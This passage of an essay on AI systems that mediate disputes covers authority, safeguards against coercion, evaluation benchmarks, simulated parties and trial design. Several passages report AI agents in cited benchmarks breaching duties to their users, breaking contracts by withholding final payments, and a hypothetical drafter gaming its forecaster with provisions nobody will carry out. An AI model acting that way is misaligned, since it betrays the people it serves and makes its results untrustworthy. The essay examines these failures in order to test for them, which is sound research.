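Howard Raiffa, a Harvard economist, proposed another method in *Post-settlement settlements*. As Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, the parties look for improvements after reaching agreement. If they can't find a change that both prefer, the first agreement stands. In effect, it becomes each party's new no-deal value, so they can discuss their priorities with less fear of losing the deal.

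Suppose A and B have agreed on X, and A then realises that the villages are in danger. Y would raise A's value from 40 to 70 and B's from 55 to 68, so both should want to switch. If A hadn't realised this, it would believe that Y would leave it 15 points worse off, and it would refuse. The extra round therefore helps only if the parties have learned something new or are now willing to reveal something they had withheld.

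A post-settlement settlement also can't help a party whose loss is the other side's gain. The buyer in the jersey dispute, having won a full refund, would have little reason to give any of it back. Parties who expect a second round may save their concessions for it. The practice doesn't seem to be widely used. Safari Books Online's *Truth 23. Postsettlement settlements* reports that its author had never met a business person who knew about it.

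### Who decides

A system that replaces people's demands with its own estimate of their needs takes authority away from them, even if the estimate is good. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that "only [the parties] can make the decision", and a divorce mediator said that pushing a couple to agree would be overstepping.

How serious the objection is depends on what the system does about draft X.

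| Response | What the system does | What A can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks whether troops in the hills would threaten anything A cares about | Answer, or decline to |
| Warning | Shows A the draft and points out the danger to the villages | Sign it anyway |
| Withholding | Keeps the draft from A | Choose only among the other drafts |
| Overriding | Commits A to draft Y, whatever A prefers | Nothing, unless A can undo the decision |

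Asking and warning leave the decision to A, provided they stop short of pressure. Ten warnings about the same clause are pressure, and a worried tone can steer A as effectively as a rule. Taking A's list literally doesn't avoid paternalism either, because recommending X without comment assumes on A's behalf that the villages don't matter.

Withholding drafts is harder to judge, because a system that writes hundreds of them can't show them all. The parties should at least be able to ask which drafts it rejected and why, and to bring one back. The 10% limit would then restrict what the system recommends, but A could still sign a settlement outside it. Overriding the parties is acceptable only if they have knowingly given someone that power, as they do in arbitration, or if the law has granted it.

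A rigid safeguard can block a settlement that serves a client's interests. Ana, a divorce mediator, described clients who want to leave abusive marriages quickly and knowingly accept less than a court might award. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined an AI system that would screen cases for signs of domestic violence and stop the mediation when the risk looked high. Such a system might identify the abuse correctly and still close off the client's best way out. A risk limit could do the same if the system based the no-deal value on typical court awards. Those awards don't reflect the harm another year of marriage could do her, so the client has to help set that value.

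Yet a frightened person may also accept bad terms because an abuser has told them to. Ivy once held a half-hour session that seemed to go well, then received a message from the husband saying his wife was verbally abusive and they couldn't continue together. An AI system might easily misread such a case, since an abuser can seem calm while the victim seems confused or hostile. A good system would talk to each person privately, explain what a court might award and ask whether anyone was pressing them to sign. If there were still signs of coercion, it should pause and call in a human mediator. Pausing wouldn't overrule a free choice, because the person may not be choosing freely.

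Bad faith can also distort the process. Noah, a business mediator, described lawyers who came to mediation to posture. Garcia Ayala and colleagues considered a system that would display each side's position and the zone of possible agreement. Such a system might treat a lawyer's extreme demand as a real limit, making a deal look further away than it was. If the mediator removed the demand, the lawyer could complain of bias. The system could instead prompt the client company's chief executive to confirm the demand, without judging the lawyer's motives.

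Even well-meaning people may want different things from the system. When Caleb and his junior colleague Jose mediated a conflict between two groups of students, Caleb valued strict impartiality, while Jose used Spanish slang to build rapport with one group. Jose then began to criticise what the students said, and the other group withdrew. A system that enforced the mediators' original plan might have caught the problem, but it would also have interrupted the rapport that Caleb had brought Jose in to build. The people who pay for the system have their own priorities too. Garcia Ayala and colleagues note that if the system's price depends on the number of agreements, it may favour whoever is best placed to decide quickly.

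The AI systems in the study are hypothetical and untested. The interviews are better evidence of how mediators' problems arise than of how often an AI system would make them worse. One mediator, Lina, did report a real case in which an AI system suggested a settlement figure, the parties became fixed on it, and the talks stalled. This case is a practical reason to show several options, or a range with the assumptions behind it, before naming a single number.

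Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about values can still agree on standards for a particular AI system's role. Before talks begin, A and B could decide what the mediator may ask, how much risk should trigger a warning, who will see their private answers and when a human should take over. These rules are probably easier to agree on than the border. But a stronger party might dictate them too, so the developer would still need to set some minimum protections that neither side could bargain away.

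Some mediators do more than give a warning. In one divorce, a mediator called Stephen found that "the husband wanted the wife on the street", and he persuaded him to accept a fairer agreement. The result seems good, but Stephen did this in one case, where he could see the couple and was accountable for his judgement. An AI system could apply the same pressure privately in thousands of cases. Faced with that husband, it would do better to refuse to draft his terms, explain why and bring in a human mediator.

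## How to test whether a generated settlement will last

A developer who adds all these safeguards still has to find out whether they work, which takes several measures at different times.

| Measure | When to take it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | At signature | Whether each party consents | Pressure, flattery and forgotten issues |
| Understanding | Just before signature | Whether the parties expect the same things to happen | Whether those things will do them any good |
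| Satisfaction | The same day | How the parties feel about the terms and the process | Consequences that nobody has felt yet |
| Regret | Weeks or months later | Whether the parties would sign again | Better deals that they never heard about |
| Compliance | When each promise falls due | Who has done what they promised | Whether the promises were worth having |
| Return to dispute | Over a year or more | Whether the quarrel has restarted | Parties who have simply given up |
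| Interests served | Over a year or more | Whether the settlement met the needs behind the demands | Needs that nobody recorded |

An evaluator can easily test whether the parties understand the settlement the same way by asking each one separately what it would require in a few specific situations, then comparing their answers. In the dispute over the valley, the answers would have shown before ratification that the two countries expected different borders.

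Interests are the hardest to measure, because the evaluator needs a record from before the talks. Someone who doesn't work on the AI mediator could ask each party in private what it most needs, and keep the answers from the system. If a tenant most needed their children to finish the school year where they were, the evaluator would check a year later whether they had, regardless of what happened to the rent. People's needs change, so the evaluator should also ask again at that point, and report how well the settlement met both the original needs and the current ones.

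A later measure can contradict an earlier one because people learn something, as the shoppers did when their new televisions disappointed them, because their circumstances change, or because the two measures cover different disputes. Suppose one mediator settles 60 of 100 disputes, and 12 of the settlements fail. A more persuasive mediator settles the same 60 with the same results, plus 30 harder disputes, half of which fail. The second mediator's failure rate is 30% rather than 20%, but 63 of its settlements last, compared with 48. Evaluators should count every dispute that came in, not just those that ended in agreement. They also need to know what happened to the 15 extra pairs whose settlements failed, because those pairs may have been better off not signing.

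### Benchmarks that look past acceptance

Recent benchmarks of AI mediators mostly don't measure what happens after the conversation ends. *ProMediate* (2025) measures how far a mediator moves a group towards consensus and how quickly it responds. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, rebuilt 972 real mediations from Chinese casebooks and tracked how each party's attitude changed during the talks. They looked beyond success rates because, in a separate collection of emotional-support conversations, they found that some successful conversations had helped people far more than others of the same length.

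In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as mediators in 40 simulated conflicts that had each ended in deadlock three times without one. On average, the best model closed about a third of the remaining gap in consensus. Yun and colleagues scored consensus because they could do so consistently across different kinds of conflict, and left satisfaction, fairness and trust for later work.

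Benchmarks of AI negotiators, which have no mediator, have gone further. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) had 17 open models negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated user. In 48% of the negotiations that ended in agreement, the model breached a duty to that user, for example by revealing the lowest offer the user would take. In 30% of the situations, the user tightened the limits partway through, and an agreement that met only the old limits counted as a breach.

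*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) also tests what happens after a contract is signed. Two AI agents, a customer and a supplier, negotiate a catering contract and then carry one out over 11 simulated weeks, while food prices change and deliveries go missing. The agents agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts failed to leave both sides better off than no deal.

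To study compliance, the researchers gave the agents 180 ready-made contracts and a partner that kept its promises for as long as they did. Depending on the model and its role, the agents broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6-Sol in the role of customer broke contracts most often, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Breaches were about as common when the contract was easy to keep. They became much rarer when the researchers told the agents not to break contracts or told them they would deal with the same partner again.

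Sajja and colleagues told the agents only to maximise their own gain, so the figures are a poor guide to how often people would cheat. The experiment also doesn't show whether better negotiation leads to fewer breaches, because the contracts in the compliance test were ready-made. But the design tests reaching an agreement separately from keeping it, and a test of AI mediators needs to do the same.

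In Wyse, Bustos and colleagues' *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), two AI players cross a board of coloured squares and need each other's chips to make some of their moves. In one version, they promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, and the researchers count the broken promises. In others, the players first negotiate a contract that the game enforces. These contracts sometimes produced better joint results than trading alone. A developer could use the same comparison to learn whether a mediator's settlements depend on outside enforcement.

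### A simulation with hidden interests

A developer could combine these ideas in a test for AI mediators:

1. Write out each simulated party's interests in full, with a weight for each and a no-deal value.
2. Leave some of those interests off the list of terms that the party states.
3. Decide what would bring each missing interest to light, such as a direct question, a private conversation or a draft that threatens it.
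4. Let the mediator see only the stated terms and whatever it can learn by talking to the parties.
5. Let the parties accept or refuse the draft on the basis of what they know by then.
6. Score the draft on the full list of interests.
7. Change the parties' power, costs or leaders, and check who would still comply.

In the border dispute, A's full list would include the safety of the villages, but the instructions for the program playing A would leave that item out at first. The test would add it only when the mediator asked about the hills or showed A a draft that put troops there. If the item were included from the start, the program might mention the villages unprompted, and the mediator would get credit for a question it never asked.

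The mediator in Yun and colleagues' benchmark already works without seeing the parties' preferences. The main change would be to score how well a settlement serves the parties' hidden interests instead of scoring consensus. In some disputes, every possible settlement should also leave at least one side no better off than with no deal, so that a mediator that always finds an agreement would fail. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in a test of price bargaining. The leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but differed in how much they gained and how well they read the other side.

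Zhang and colleagues also rerun negotiations after telling the agent what the other side is hiding, which helps locate the fault. Suppose a mediator's drafts are worth an average of 58 points to the parties. The average rises to 66 when the developer tells the mediator the parties' hidden interests, and the best possible drafts would average 70. The mediator then loses 8 points by failing to find out what the parties need and 4 by making poor use of what it knows.

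The last step applies to drafts that have scored well so far. Draft Y keeps B's troops out of the hills but doesn't specify who will check this. Suppose draft Z adds inspectors, which lowers the draft's value to each state by 3 points. The table gives invented values for B after each change.

| Change after signing | Y: B keeps it | Y: B breaks it | Z: B keeps it | Z: B breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
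| None | 68 | 50 | 65 | 47 |
| B's army becomes much stronger | 68 | 74 | 65 | 60 |
| Keeping the agreement costs B 20 points more | 48 | 50 | 45 | 47 |
| B's new leader cares more about the hills | 60 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

Y would score higher on a test at signature, because both states get more from it. But all three changes give B a reason to break Y, while only the rise in costs gives it a reason to break Z. Inspectors would spot B's troops before B had gained much from moving them. They can't help with rising costs, so the states would need something like a review clause for those.

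This calculation shows who would gain by cheating. A developer could also let the simulated parties decide for themselves whether to cheat. The results may differ, since an agent may keep a promise that no longer benefits it or overlook a chance to cheat. Developers should vary the hidden interests and the later changes, and hold some back for a final test. Otherwise the mediator may learn to assume that every state has the same hidden interest, such as protecting villages below the hills.

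### Whether simulated parties behave like people

Passing this test shows only that a mediator can handle simulated parties. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shop tasks that researchers usually run with simulated customers. The AI service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, volunteered more details at the start and complained less when things went wrong, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

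This is a serious problem for a test of hidden interests, which depends on parties who don't volunteer everything. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so newer models may not fix the problem. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more realistic, it became less like people overall.

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, used four models to simulate the quarrel over the basketball jersey. The parties simulated by Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away from 53% of the disputes, and those simulated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet from almost none. According to Hale and Gratch, about one in five of the human disputes in the original collection ended without agreement. The simulated parties were angrier than people on average, but their anger varied less from one dispute to another. These models are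 now old, but the difference between their results shows how much a settlement rate can depend on which model simulates the parties.

Small choices in the set-up can also change whether the agents agree. In Andric's *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), five AI agents bargained over a regulation for 15 turns, and an authority decided whatever they left unresolved. Without structured notes, they failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. When each agent kept short private notes on concessions and open issues, most runs ended in agreement. In some cases they agreed so regularly that Andric considered this implausible too.

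The failures were easy to miss. With its reasoning mode on, one model made varied moves, softened its position in 93% of runs and never followed the same path twice, yet all 15 runs ended without agreement. Andric therefore recommends checking the range of outcomes as well as how lifelike the conversations look. Checking outcomes alone can also mislead. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI agents achieved similar total gains in different ways. The AI agents made cautious offers that were usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

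Simulated parties may also misjudge their own satisfaction. Zhou and colleagues found that AI raters scored conversations higher than the participants did, and Chen and colleagues' AI judge agreed with legal experts less on satisfaction than on any other measure.

None of this makes simulation useless. *Personality engineering with AI agents* describes a design that uses simulations alongside human participants instead of replacing them. In its simplest form, the researcher runs every case in simulation and some of them with people as well, then corrects for the difference:

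$$\text{estimate} = \bar{f}_{\text{all}} + \bigl(\bar{y}_{\text{people}} - \bar{f}_{\text{same cases}}\bigr).$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the average simulated result and $\bar{y}$ is the average human result. Suppose 10% of parties regret their settlement in 1,000 simulated disputes. In 100 of those disputes, the simulation gives 8% but real people report 25%. The corrected estimate is 10% + (25% − 8%) = 27%. This will be more precise than using the 100 human cases alone if the simulation predicts which disputes lead to regret, but otherwise the simulation only adds noise.

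### Backtesting on peace agreements

Another approach is a backtest, in which a system reads the text of a past agreement whose outcome is known, along with what people knew on the day of signing, and forecasts whether it will hold. Fighting between the signatories resumed after 10 of the 34 agreements (29%) in Joshi and colleagues' implementation data. Always predicting peace would therefore be right 71% of the time, so a system with 70% accuracy would do slightly worse than that.

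A language model's training data probably includes the outcomes of past agreements. A model given the text of the Lusaka Protocol may base its forecast on Angola's later return to war, and removing the names won't help much if details about the troops and their camps identify the country. A developer can check for this by asking for a second forecast based on the agreement's title alone. If that forecast is just as accurate, the model is probably using the known outcome or general information about the country, and the text has contributed little. Agreements signed after the model's training data ends would make a fairer test, but they are few, and the model will be obsolete by the time their five-year outcomes are known.

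The text of a settlement also depends on the conflict that produced it. Williams found that harder wars tend to produce stronger agreements, so a system might learn to associate elaborate safeguards with failure. Developers should compare it with a simple forecaster that uses only facts from before the talks, such as the length of the war and the number of armed groups. Even if adding the text improves the forecast, that may be because the text reflects how much the parties wanted peace. A drafter needs to know what would have happened if the same parties had signed a different text, and the historical record doesn't show that.

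A drafting system rewarded by such a forecaster can also raise its score by adding provisions that nobody will carry out. If the forecaster has learned that agreements with inclusive commissions last longer, the system can add a commission to every draft, even if nobody intends to pay for it or attend its meetings. Developers could weight each provision by the probability that the parties will carry it out, but they would have to estimate that probability from past agreements. The signatories of those agreements chose their own promises, so the estimate would be too high for a promise that neither side had asked for. It would help to credit a provision only if the draft names who will do the work, who will pay and by when, and both parties have separately confirmed that they can do it.

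### How many settlements a test needs

Peace agreements are also too few for a proper trial. Suppose 29% of ordinary settlements fail, and a developer hopes that a new system will cut this to 15%. Researchers usually want a test that would detect such an improvement 80% of the time (its power) and report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, the number of settlements needed in each group is about

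$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With failure rates of 0.29 and 0.15, the formula gives 134.

| Failure rate with the new system, against 29% without it | Settlements needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65 |
| 15% | 134 |
| 20% | 355 |
| 25% | 1,930 |

A test would need 268 settlements to detect even a halving of the failure rate. The implementation data covers 34 comprehensive peace agreements, signed over about 24 years. At that rate, collecting 268 would take almost two centuries, even if warring parties let researchers assign their mediators at random. With the 34 agreements split into two groups of 17, the test would have had about a 17% chance of detecting the improvement.

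Trials should therefore begin with disputes that are common, end quickly and do little damage if the system gets them wrong. Refund disputes on an online marketplace are a good choice, because the marketplace already records who paid, who returned the goods and who complained again.

### A trial with refund disputes

The trial could compare two AI mediators. One would recommend the draft it expects both parties to accept most readily. The other would ask both parties why they want what they demand, discard any draft that either party would gain from breaking, and let them choose from the rest. Everyone would consent before taking part and could switch to the marketplace's usual process at any time.

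Sellers have many disputes, and a seller that learned a trick with the first mediator might try it on the second, so the researchers should assign each seller at random to one mediator for the whole trial. A dispute would count as a failure if the parties reached no settlement, or if they broke the settlement or reopened the dispute within six months. If 40% of disputes failed with the first mediator and 35% with the second, the trial would need 1,468 disputes in each group, according to the sample-size formula.

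Disputes involving the same seller tend to turn out alike, so each one adds less information than an unrelated dispute would. If each seller has $m$ disputes and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the researchers should multiply the number by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With ten disputes for each seller and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1.45, which raises the number to 2,129 in each group.

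| When | What the researchers collect |
|---|---|
| Before the talks | Each party's needs, which an interviewer records and keeps from the mediator |
| Before acceptance | Each party's answers to three questions about what the terms would require |
| The same day | Satisfaction, and whether anyone felt under pressure |
| Two weeks later | Regret, and records of payments and returns |
| Six months later | Regret again, new complaints, and whether the settlement met the recorded needs |

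Some disputes have no settlement worth signing, and a good mediator may leave more of them unsettled. The researchers should also follow up with the people who refused to settle, and report how well their needs were met alongside the failure rate.

Studies of human mediation have followed people for between a few weeks and 12 years, but Bergen and Kraus last surveyed their students right after the conversation. Longer follow-up is practical. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) studied 400 people, some of whom talked with an AI system meant to make them more open to being wrong. At least 346 of the 400 responded again two weeks later, and the effect had not faded. Being reminded of a dispute is less pleasant, so a refund trial will probably lose more people.

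The researchers should decide before the trial how to handle missing replies. The marketplace has records of payments, so measuring those doesn't depend on replies. To measure regret, the researchers could send two reminders, telephone a random sample of those who still don't answer, and report how different the missing answers would have to be from the others to change the result.

Suppose each group has 500 buyers. In the first group, 400 reply and 80 of them (20%) regret the settlement. In the second, 350 reply and 49 of them (14%) regret it. If the 100 missing buyers in the first group resemble those who replied, 100 of its 500 buyers have regrets. The second mediator's advantage would then disappear if 51 of the 150 missing buyers in the second group, or 34%, had regrets. That is well above the 14% among those who replied, but people who feel cheated may not bother to answer a survey,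 so how seriously to take the result would depend on what the telephone calls find.

A good result in a trial on refund disputes would justify another trial on tenants' deposits or unpaid invoices, where people have more to lose and promises take longer to carry out. It would be weak evidence about custody or border disputes. Most refund cases are over within a few weeks, so they would hardly test review clauses, staged promises or whether an agreement can survive a change of leader.
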